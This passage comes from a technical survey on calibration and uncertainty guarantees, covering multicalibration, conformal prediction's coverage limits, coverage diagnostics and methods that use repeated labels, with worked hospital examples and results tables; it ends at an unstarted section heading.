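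Tossing the coin once per input and keeping the result would not work here, because the expected calibration error (ECE) would be at least 1/6 whichever of the two scores each input received. Noarov and Roth avoid this by first using part of the data to estimate a range for each input's true probability. The range is narrow for inputs that occur often and wide for rare ones, and the model may choose only scores near it. Fixing the random choices then adds little error, because the scores for common inputs can vary only slightly and each rare input has little effect on the total. The resulting model gives every input a fixed score and still needs only about 1/ε³ cases, compared with about 1/ε⁶ for the best earlier method of this kind.

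For the compromise between calibration and multiaccuracy, by contrast, Lu and colleagues prove that randomized models need less data. The amount of data needed rises steeply when a model has to predict several linked quantities. A hospital planning its beds might want to predict the average length of stay, its variance and its skewness, which reflects how often a few patients stay very long. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting k such quantities together requires about 1/ε^(k+2) cases if k is at least 2.

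| Guarantee | Growth | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, randomized scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| Calibration and multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 2,900 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Multicalibration of three linked quantities | 1/ε⁵ | 3,200,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

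The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing the rows but not for planning a study. They also describe the worst case, and real data may be much easier.

### Does it help in practice?

Hansen, Devic and colleagues studied this question in *When is multicalibration post-processing necessary?* (2024). According to the summary in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), they found that on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression worked better than holding back part of the training data for patching, even when they judged the models by multicalibration.

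This may be because patching any large gap in a listed group lowers the Brier score. If training has already brought the score close to its minimum, few large gaps remain to patch, and holding back data for patching makes the original model worse.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), engineers at Meta, report more favourable results in *MCGRAD*. They argue that companies have rarely used multicalibration because engineers struggle to list the groups that matter. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features. It trains a set of decision trees to correct the model's errors, using the features and the current score as inputs. A tree can split on both, so it can find a group such as "under 30, in this country, with a score above 0.8" without anyone naming it. The corrected scores become an input for the next round. Training stops when another round doesn't lower the loss on held-out data,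 so if the first round doesn't help, the model stays as it was.

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with several alternatives on 11 public datasets. They measured the improvement on a short list of groups and on a very large set of automatically generated ones.

| Method | Average reduction in error, listed groups | Average reduction in error, generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56% |
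| A tree-based method that needs a list of groups | 51% | 12% |
| The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 10% |

The original algorithm helped the groups on its list but almost nobody else. Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, because isotonic regression did much worse here. But this comparison started from a logistic regression, which leaves a lot for decision trees to improve. The two studies also measured multicalibration differently, so both results could be right.

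The production tests started from stronger models. Meta ran randomized A/B tests on 27 decision-tree models that had already been recalibrated with Platt scaling. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta deployed those versions. A measure of ranking quality also improved on 24 and did not change on the other three. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, so these gains must come from information that the original scores had missed, which means MCGrad reduced the grouping loss.

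Tax and colleagues then evaluated MCGrad on 120 other models. The log-loss fell for 89% of them and the ECE for 86%. In a second round with 65 models, the log-loss fell for 80% and the ECE for 86%. But in the worst tenth of models, the ECE rose by at least 8% in the first round and at least 26% in the second. When Tax and colleagues examined some of these models, they mostly found mistakes by engineers, such as training and test data from different populations. Such mistakes reasonably explain poor test results, but populations also change after a hospital or company starts using a model, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can then do harm.

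None of these tests show what happened to rare, dangerous cases. The study's measure of multicalibration does take the worst result over all groups, but it ranks groups by the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, not by the size of the error. At a score of 0.9, a 1-point gap in a group of 100,000 is more than ten standard errors from zero, while a 10-point gap in a group of 100 is only about three. The measure would therefore rank the first group as worse.

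### Groups based on a model's reasoning

For a language model, the obvious groups are topics, such as medicine or law. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be more informative about a particular answer than the topic is. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata tested this idea in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*.

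Qwen3-8B answered questions from four benchmarks and was then asked whether each answer was correct. The score was its probability of replying "True". A second model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim, or treated at least two answers as plausible. Each question defined one group.

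Topic groups can miss a lot. In one result, answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated after patching by topic.

| Computer-security answers scored 70–80% | Average score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning treats several answers as plausible | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The percentages imply 17 right answers out of 34 in the second row and 48 out of 53 in the third. The 95% intervals are roughly 34–66% and 80–96%, so for this group alone, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But this group was picked as an illustration from 39 topics, many score ranges and ten questions, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

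The overall results are better evidence. Here are the Brier scores on questions that had not been used for patching.

| Scores | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Patched by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Patched by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
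| Patched by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% (PopQA) and 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the gain came from better separating right answers from wrong ones within a topic. The method only requires that features of the written reasoning correlate with errors. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

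However, most of the individual error remains. These questions have fixed answers, so the square root of the Brier score is the typical distance between a score and q. On MMLU, this distance is 36 percentage points after patching by topic and 33 after patching by both.

The corrections can also fail on new kinds of question. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions correctly and 83% of the MMLU questions. Fitting topic patches on PopQA and applying them to MMLU worsened the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.432, because the patches lowered confidence scores that were justified on MMLU. Patching by both kinds of group worsened it only to 0.269. Across all 12 pairings of two different benchmarks, patching by both did better than patching by topic alone, and in 11 it improved on the original scores.

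## Can coverage be guaranteed for each input?

Calibrating on many subgroups protects only the groups on the list, and it protects small groups only weakly. *Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee that holds for any model and any amount of data, but the guarantee is still an average over all cases. The method produces a *prediction set*, a list of labels or a range of values that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A hospital could act when the set contains one diagnosis and defer when it contains several.

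### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is *split conformal prediction*, which trains the model only once. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and we want intervals that contain the true length of stay 80% of the time.

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts and train the model on one of them.
2. Measure the model's error on each case in the other part, called the *calibration set*. For nine patients, the errors might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 4.0 days.
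3. Take the kth smallest of the n errors as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and α is the share of misses we allow. Here α = 0.2 and n = 9, so k = 8 and the threshold is 2.6 days.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome that would make the model's error no larger than the threshold. If the model predicts 6 days, the interval runs from 3.4 to 8.6 days.

For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 4.0 days. For 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval has to be infinite.

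The same steps work for labels if the "error" is one minus the probability the model gives the true label. With a threshold of 0.7, the set contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

The proof needs only *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. This holds if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population. If we sort the new patient's error together with the nine calibration errors, it is equally likely to land in any of the ten places, so it is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10. If it is, at most seven calibration errors are smaller, so it is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration error, 2.6 days, and the interval contains the true outcome.

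In general, the coverage is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) adds that it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if the errors have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. The argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A bad model has large errors, so its intervals are wide, but their coverage is still at least 1 − α.

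### What the average hides

This guarantee is *marginal coverage*, which averages over all the patients who might arrive. If a method has 95% coverage for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the rest, its marginal coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, describes a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could be unhappy with calling its error rate 5%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 and the guarantee could still hold, provided that higher coverage among older patients makes up for it.

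In the 1,000-case example, if each set contains only the model's answer, coverage is 90% overall, but 99% on the easy cases and 54% on the hard ones. Marginal coverage hides the same errors as calibration does. It also doesn't guarantee the same coverage among cases where the set contains a single diagnosis, which are the ones a hospital would act on.

Coverage can be especially poor for unusual inputs. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider an input and an outcome that are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a disc with a radius of 2.15. If we use this disc for prediction, coverage is 97% for an input of 0. For the 3% of inputs more than 2.15 from 0, the prediction set is empty, so coverage is zero.

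Patients would prefer *conditional coverage*, which requires the set to contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α for each input x.

### An input that never repeats

Without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each input, known as conditional coverage. Vovk proved this for both numerical outcomes and labels, and Lei and Wasserman also proved it for numerical outcomes. The result applies to inputs that have no chance of appearing twice, such as a patient's file with many exact measurements. We see each such input at most once, so we cannot measure its error rate, and other patients' outcomes help only if we assume that they resemble this patient's.

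Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give a short proof in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. Here is how it works for a model that sorts tissue images into nine types.

1. Take any method that has 90% coverage at every input, whatever the source of the data, and pick one image, x₀.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only at x₀, where all nine types are equally likely.
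3. In the second world, the set for x₀ must contain a randomly chosen type with probability at least 90%. It must therefore contain at least 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 types on average.
4. The training data almost never include x₀, so they look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore give equally large sets in the real world.

This argument applies to every such image, including those where the correct type is obvious. A method that ignores the image and lists all nine types 90% of the time and none otherwise would do just as well. If the outcome is a number, we can repeat the argument with ever wider ranges of possible values, so the expected length of the interval is infinite.

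Tibshirani and colleagues reach this result by treating a prediction set as the outcomes that a statistical test fails to reject. The set's error rate is the chance that the test rejects the true outcome, and the set is smaller when the test has more power to reject false outcomes. A test that is valid at every input has no more power at x₀ than one that rejects at random. They also show that any method with guaranteed marginal coverage for all exchangeable data must be a form of conformal prediction, so no other kind of method offers the same guarantee.

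This limit does not apply to inputs that recur often enough. As Vovk notes, a method can give narrow predictions for such an input by using only the cases that match it exactly, if there are enough of them. Collecting repeated outcomes for the same input would have a similar effect. Neither approach helps much if the input is very rare. If x₀ has probability p, the two worlds can produce different training data only when x₀ appears among the n training cases, which happens with probability at most np. The prediction set must then contain at least (0.9 − np) × 9 types on average. For an image with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 training cases, the average is at least 8.01 of the nine types.

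### Every group above a certain size

A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of its patients. Barber and colleagues study the general form of this guarantee, which requires coverage of 1 − α within every subset of inputs whose share of the population is at least δ.

A simple way to guarantee coverage in every group above a certain size is to raise marginal coverage. Suppose a method misses the true outcome for at most a share αδ of all patients. Even if all these misses fall in one group that makes up a share δ of patients, the group's error rate is at most αδ/δ = α. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of patients (α = 0.1, δ = 0.01), the hospital would need marginal coverage of 99.9%.

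That is expensive, as the following table shows. The last column assumes that the model's errors have the same normal distribution for everybody.

| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Calibration cases needed for a finite interval | Width compared with an ordinary 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 90% | 9 | 1.0 |
| 10% of patients | 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| 1% of patients | 99.9% | 999 | 2.0 |
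| 0.1% of patients | 99.99% | 9,999 | 2.4 |

Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. A method can narrow the average interval by occasionally giving an empty set, but by less than 1% in the third row. The hospital would have to double the width of its intervals even though, in this example, no group is harder to predict than any other.

The requirement is so hard to meet because it covers groups that nobody could identify. Imagine a list of a trillion patients, each with an outcome fixed in advance, and suppose that every patient who arrives is drawn from this list at random. A sample of 10,000 training cases would almost certainly contain no repeats, so the data would look as if each outcome were decided by chance when the patient arrived. But because the outcomes are fixed, the patients whose outcomes the interval misses are a group defined by the input. If this group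 makes up less than 1% of the list, we can add other patients until it reaches 1%. Keeping the error rate in that group below 10% then means missing at most 0.1% of all patients.

### A range for the true probability

A patient might want a range for the true conditional probability q(x), such as "your risk is between 85% and 95%", instead of a set of outcomes. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studies ranges that contain q(x) for at least 90% of patients on average, whatever distribution the data come from. This requirement is weaker than coverage for each patient, but it still forces the ranges to be wide.

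If no input repeats, the data look the same whether q is 0.9 in every case or 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the range has to be valid either way. When q is always 0 or 1, it equals the outcome, so a range that contains q(x) with 90% probability must also contain the outcome with 90% probability. The same must then be true when q is 0.9.

Barber uses this to derive a minimum average length for the ranges that does not depend on the number of training cases. The values for 90% ranges follow.

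| True conditional probabilities | Minimum average length of the range |
|---|---|
| q = 0.5 in every case | 0.90 |
| q = 0.9 in every case | 0.50 |
| q = 0.99 for 80% of cases, 0.54 for 20% | 0.21 |

The last row has the same proportions as the 1,000-case example. The average width is smallest when the ranges are about 7 percentage points wide on the easy cases and 75 on the hard ones. So even with unlimited data, a method with this guarantee would give nearly useless ranges for the cases where the model is overconfident.

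The same difficulty affects other summaries of outcomes for patients with a given file. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions, estimating the median outcome for a given input is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. Calibration avoids the problem because it concerns all cases with the same score, of which there can be many.

### Groups chosen in advance

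Coverage can be achieved within each group on a limited list. If the groups don't overlap, split conformal prediction can be run separately in each. If a feature marked the 200 hard cases, a hospital could calculate a separate threshold for them. To reach 90% coverage, the prediction sets for those cases would usually have to include more than the model's own answer, which would be a reason to defer.

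Vovk shows that the groups can also depend on the true label. To decide whether "malignant" belongs in a new patient's set, the method compares the patient only with malignant calibration cases. With a 90% target, this guarantees that the sets include "malignant" for at least 90% of patients who have cancer. Marginal coverage would allow the sets to miss most cancers if cancer were rare enough. But the guarantee is still an average over all patients with cancer, including obvious and subtle cases.

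Overlapping groups are harder because each patient has several candidate thresholds. Barber and colleagues use the largest one, which protects every group but can make the intervals much too wide. Gibbs and colleagues instead fit a threshold that depends on the patient. It might be 2 days for everybody, plus 1 day for patients over 60 and 1.5 days for patients with diabetes.

They choose these amounts by *quantile regression*. The penalty for a calibration error is 1 − α times its distance from the fitted threshold if it is above the threshold, and α times that distance if it is below. For 90% coverage, the penalty is therefore nine times as large for an error above the threshold as for one equally far below it. The total penalty is lowest when about 90% of the errors in every listed group are below the threshold. The method also includes the new patient in the calculation, with each possible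 outcome in turn, so that exchangeability still applies.

The resulting coverage in each group is at least 1 − α. If the errors have a continuous distribution, it is at most

1 − α + (number of groups)/((n + 1) × the group's share of all cases).

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage in a group with half of all patients must be between 90% and 90.4%. For a group with 1% of patients, the upper limit is above 100%, so the prediction sets could be far too large. A version of the method that randomizes the sets slightly has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

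As with multicalibration, these guarantees leave out combinations that nobody listed, and adding more groups helps only up to a point. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. If the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee requires prediction sets as large as those needed to protect every group of the same minimum size.

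Groups of similar patients are much simpler. If each file has d numerical features and each group contains all patients within some distance of a point, the VC dimension is only d + 1. The guarantee is practical once the smallest protected group has many times d + 1 calibration cases. But someone has to decide what counts as similar, and the guarantee is an average over everyone in the group.

### Changes in the mix of patients

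Gibbs and colleagues treat coverage for groups as a special case of coverage under changes in the mix of inputs. Conditional coverage is equivalent to marginal coverage under every possible change, because the mix could always shift until one particular kind of patient dominates. No method can usefully guarantee coverage under all such changes, but a method can guarantee it for a chosen family of them. For example, a hospital might want coverage to hold if its patients became older by some unknown amount.

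The family has to be simple enough for the data. For richer families, Gibbs and colleagues cannot guarantee 90% coverage, but they can estimate the coverage under each change in the mix of patients. Both the guarantee and the estimates assume that only the mix changes and that patients with the same file still have the same distribution of outcomes. A new treatment that shortened hospital stays would break that assumption.

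*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this method gave much larger prediction sets than necessary in its experiments, partly because of the stronger guarantee. The method also needs a new calculation for every patient. An older approach, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), gives more weight to calibration cases near a chosen input, so the guarantee covers a small neighbourhood around it. Each new input requires recomputing the whole set of predictions.

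### One calibration set, many patients

Marginal coverage also averages over the calibration data. If many hospitals each drew their own calibration set, their coverage would average at least 90%, but some would have much less. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this makes the usual guarantee misleading in medicine. A hospital typically calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for many patients, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. Supporters often point out that the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, which is appealing when data are scarce, but that doesn't prevent this problem.

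Kladny and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They aimed for 90% coverage and calibrated the classifier many times on different small sets of images. With ten images, coverage was below 85% in 19% of the calibrations. With 200 images, it never fell below 85%.

Theory predicts nearly the same result. With ten cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the ten errors. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten errors fall in the lowest 85% of the error distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Vovk's exact formula gives the values for larger sets, assuming no ties.

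| Calibration cases | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 11% | 83% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | Less than 0.001% | 88% |

The last column gives a guarantee of *sample-conditional coverage*, which applies to the particular calibration set a hospital has. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives a short proof of a simpler bound. With n calibration cases, the chance that coverage falls short of the target by more than γ is at most exp(−2nγ²). This bound is loose, giving 37% for 200 cases and a shortfall of 5 percentage points, compared with 1.5% in the table. The paper also derives a sharper version and extends it to groups, where the possible shortfall is larger for rarer groups.

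Sample-conditional guarantees seem useful even for a hospital with a few hundred cases, although Kladny and colleagues consider them useful only for very large calibration sets. With 200 cases, the usual threshold for 90% coverage is the 181st smallest error. If the hospital uses the 188th smallest instead, more than 95% of calibration sets will give coverage of at least 90%, and average coverage rises only to 93.5%.

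The criticism is much stronger for very small sets. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest error is too low a threshold to give 95% confidence in 90% coverage. This is the rule of three again, and each group for which the hospital wants the guarantee needs at least 29 cases of its own. A larger calibration set also doesn't prevent coverage from differing between patients. A hospital with a million calibration cases could be almost certain of 90% coverage overall and still have 45% coverage for a tenth of its patients.

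### Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes

The impossibility results apply only to methods that make no assumptions about how outcomes depend on inputs. With strong enough assumptions, conditional coverage is easy to guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues note that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every input if the average outcome is a linear function of the inputs and the errors are normal with the same variance everywhere.

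A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that the distribution of outcomes changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and find a prediction set for each cell. This guarantees coverage within every cell, even without smoothness, because a cell can contain many cases even though each exact input appears only once. More data allows smaller cells. If the distribution is smooth and meets some technical conditions, coverage at every input approaches the target as the data grows.

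This can take an enormous amount of data. Barber cites a standard result on estimating the average outcome at each input. If that average cannot change abruptly but can otherwise take any form, the best possible error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many cases.

Data cannot fully confirm the smoothness assumption either. If outcomes were completely different at x₀ alone, smoothness would fail there, but the training data would almost certainly look the same. For common kinds of patient, smoothness is usually plausible, and an evaluator can at least check whether nearby cases have similar error rates. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, a coverage claim depends almost entirely on the assumption.

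### Measuring uneven coverage

Even without a guarantee, an evaluator can look for inputs where coverage is too low. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to predict from each test case's input whether its prediction set contains the true outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can have a lower expected loss under a proper scoring rule than a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier beats that forecast on unseen cases by more than chance would explain, coverage must vary across inputs.

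Braun and colleagues call the improvement the *excess risk of the target coverage* (ERT). Under the Brier score, the largest possible improvement is the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the target. In the 1,000-case example, where each set contains only the model's answer, this is 0.0324, the same as the grouping loss. They recommend a different scoring rule, for which the largest possible improvement is the average absolute difference, or 0.144 in the example. This average is easier to estimate because the classifier only has to predict whether coverage is above or below the target.

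They tested the measure on artificial data with eight features, one of which affected how much the outcome varied. Standard conformal prediction gave every case an interval of the same width. Its coverage was therefore nearly 100% in the middle of that feature's range and about 66% at the ends, and the average absolute difference from 90% was 0.098. For comparison, they built intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input. Here are the results with 1,500 test cases.

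| Measure | Same width for everybody | 90% coverage at every input |
|---|---|---|
| ERT (absolute difference) | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| Average gap over clusters of similar cases | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage in any slice of the input space | 0.740 | 0.790 |

Only the ERT was correct in both columns. The average gap over clusters was almost the same for both kinds of interval because the clusters mixed cases with high and low coverage. The search for the worst slice found apparent failures even where coverage was perfect, since some slices have low coverage by chance.

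The estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling noise, so a higher value means the classifier detected more of the uneven coverage. On eight real datasets, LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69% of the highest value any classifier reached, compared with 34% for simple clusters.

Braun and colleagues compared conformal methods on 12 real datasets. Methods designed for conditional coverage consistently had the most even coverage, but more even coverage often came with larger prediction sets.

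They also suggest using the classifier's prediction as an estimate of the coverage for a new patient. A doctor might then see "about 60%" instead of the nominal 90%. This could be a useful warning, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate for that patient, and the classifier can be overconfident too.

A low ERT is weak evidence about rare groups. Suppose the sets never contain the truth for 1% of patients and contain it for 90.9% of the rest. The average absolute difference is only 0.018, about twice the variation between repeated runs in the simulation with perfect coverage. Among 1,500 test cases, the classifier would have to learn what these patients have in common from about 15 examples.

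## What extra information would vouch for one input?

Ordinary test data have only one outcome per input, so evaluators can learn little from them about a single score. Collecting several labels for the same input, asking other models, or checking the answer directly gives evaluators more information about that case.

### Two labels for one input

Suppose a model gives one answer for each of 1,000 X-rays and scores every answer 0.9. Two doctors, drawn at random from a large pool, separately judge each answer. Let q(x) be the share of the pool that would approve the answer for X-ray x. The table shows the expected verdicts for the three sets of true probabilities compared earlier, which nobody can tell apart with only one label per case.

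| True conditional probabilities | Both approve | They disagree | Both reject | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 in every case | 810 | 180 | 10 | 0 |
| q = 0.99 in 800 cases, 0.54 in 200 | 842.4 | 115.2 | 42.4 | 0.0324 |
| q = 1 in 900 cases, 0 in 100 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0.09 |

Both doctors approve an answer with probability q², so the share of double approvals is the average of q². Subtracting the square of the average q gives the variance of q, which is the grouping loss. In the 1,000-case example, this is 0.8424 − 0.81 = 0.0324. The doctors disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so half the share of disagreements is the irreducible loss, 0.0576.

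Decision trees and similar methods find only part of the grouping loss. Pairs of labels can be used to estimate all of it, and 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.005.

The variance also limits how many cases can lie far below their score. Let D = 0.9 − q, which averages zero, and let V be its variance. If D is at least a, then (D + u)² is at least (a + u)² for any positive u. The average of (D + u)² is V + u², so the share of such cases is at most (V + u²)/(a + u)². This is smallest when u = V/a, which gives *Cantelli's inequality*:

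share of cases with q at or below 0.9 − a ≤ V/(V + a²).

With V = 0.0324 and a = 0.3, at most 26.5% of the cases can have a q of 0.6 or less. The true share is 20%. The score alone gives a slightly better limit of 25%, because q cannot exceed 1 and a larger share would pull the average below 0.9. The second label is more useful when it shows that the variance is small. If the grouping loss were 0.001, Cantelli's inequality would limit the share to 1.1%.

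All this assumes the two labels are independent. If the second doctor copies the first one's verdict in a tenth of cases, the first row of the table will show a grouping loss of 0.009 when the true value is zero. The labels also record only doctors' opinions, so if most doctors in the pool misread a certain fracture, two of them will usually agree on the wrong reading.

### Training a model to peek

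These calculations don't identify the hard cases, but one doctor's verdict on a case helps predict a second doctor's verdict on the same case. In the 1,000-case example, the chance that the second doctor approves is 0.936 if the first approved and 0.576 if the first did not. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use this relationship to train models to estimate how far their predicted probabilities may be from the true ones.

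Their model learns from pairs of labels and sees the first label while it predicts the second. The first label should change its prediction if it is averaging over inputs that it can't distinguish, but not if it has learned q for that input. Multiplying the change by the original prediction gives the variance of q: 0.9 × (0.936 − 0.9) = 0.0324. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, this variance is correct among the inputs that get the same prediction, which they call *second-order calibration*. A new patient doesn't need a second doctor, because the model can use a label it predicts itself as the first label.

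They tested this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people, so the true label frequencies for each photograph are approximately known. A harder version added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, summed over the classes.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
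|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight networks trained separately | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network with a built-in uncertainty estimate | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The same kind of network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

Training on pairs did not reduce accuracy, and only the pair-trained network reported roughly the right error on both versions.

Barber's proof that ranges for q(x) must stay wide even with unlimited data also does not apply to pairs. Johnson and colleagues use a calibration set of pairs to construct ranges for yes-or-no outcomes, and these ranges can become narrow when the scores are accurate. In the 1,000-case example, though, a 95% range would extend √(0.0324/0.05), or 80 percentage points, below the score. The 95% is also an average over inputs, so the range for a particular patient can still miss q(x).

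### More than two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of labels. Its model outputs a distribution over possible values of q. The model is *higher-order calibrated* if that distribution matches the actual distribution of q among the inputs that receive the same output.

With k labels per input, an evaluator can estimate the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵏ, so two labels give the mean and variance of q. In the 1,000-case example, three labels per input would be enough to recover 0.99, 0.54 and the 80–20 split if the evaluator knew there were exactly two groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, the evaluator can recover any distribution of q with an average error of at most 1/(2√k), or 5 percentage points with 100 labels per input, plus any error from having a limited number of cases.

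Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H to measure how well a model estimated the amount of randomness in people's labels, averaged over images with similar outputs. The error was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. Eight separately trained networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as two labels. Most of the images that the calibrated model classed as poorly learned rather than truly ambiguous were unusual pictures, such as objects at odd angles, that people found easy to identify.

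Many outcomes happen only once. A hospital can ask ten doctors to read the same scan, but it can't observe ten times whether the patient survives the next five years.

### When the answer is fixed

Repeated labels help less with questions that have one right answer. If the labellers know the answer, the second label always matches the first, as in the last row of the first table. The second label then adds no information, because the first already shows whether the model is right.

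Pairs can still help if there are many ways to give a correct answer. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about digits of pi, such as "that's an even number" or "it is spelled S I X". A statement can have a low probability either because the model doesn't know the digit or because many other true statements are possible. Seeing another answer about the same digit helps tell which explanation is right.

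The model had not learned the 2,506th digit. After reading, as a first answer, the statement that this digit is spelled S E V E N, it assigned that same statement about ten times the probability it had before. Filtering out statements whose probability changed a lot left fewer false ones than filtering by probability alone. But the method sometimes gave absurd values for malformed text, because the model was not perfectly calibrated on pairs.

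### Forecasts with a random part

Adding randomness to the forecast can also give a guarantee for each input, and it requires only one label per input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) studies predictions of quantities, such as length of stay in hospital. Ordinary calibration requires that, across all patients, outcomes fall below the predicted median half the time, below the predicted 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. *Individual calibration* requires these rates to hold for each patient, but as probabilities over the forecaster's random choices as well as chance in the outcome.

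Suppose a patient will stay exactly six days. A forecaster who doesn't use randomness can meet this requirement only by predicting six days with certainty. A randomized forecaster can pick a number r between 0 and 1 at random and announce a bell curve whose rth quantile is six days. If the curve has a standard deviation of two days, its centre is 3.4 days when r = 0.9 and 8.6 days when r = 0.1. Over many draws, six days falls below the median half the time, as required. But the patient hears only one of these forecasts, and it might be centred on 3.4 days.

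The guarantee depends entirely on the random draw. Zhao and colleagues point out that averaging several forecasts for the same patient removes it. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass. For r = 0.9, they only need to put 90% of the probability below the shortest possible stay and 10% above the longest.

A useful forecast must therefore also have a narrow curve, but this second requirement conflicts with the first. A half-day error in the forecaster's estimate of the stay can put the percentiles off by 10 points when the standard deviation is two days, but by only 2 points when it is ten. The method works best when the input almost determines the outcome.

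Randomness does prevent a consistent error that somebody could exploit. Zhao and colleagues simulated a bank that approves loans using predicted creditworthiness. When customers applied at random, randomized forecasts trained for individual calibration earned the bank less than ordinary forecasts. When customers applied only if they expected to benefit, including from the bank's mistakes, the randomized forecasts did much better.

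*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) leaves the forecast unchanged and insures the person who uses it. The insurance is designed so that each user can act as if the probability were correct, while the forecaster does not lose money in the long run. In the 1,000-case example, a hospital might pay 0.1 per case and receive 1 for every error. The payments would balance over all the cases, although the hospital would pay 20 and receive 92 for the 200 hard ones. Like decision calibration, this protects the hospital's budget but not the individual patient.

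### Asking other models

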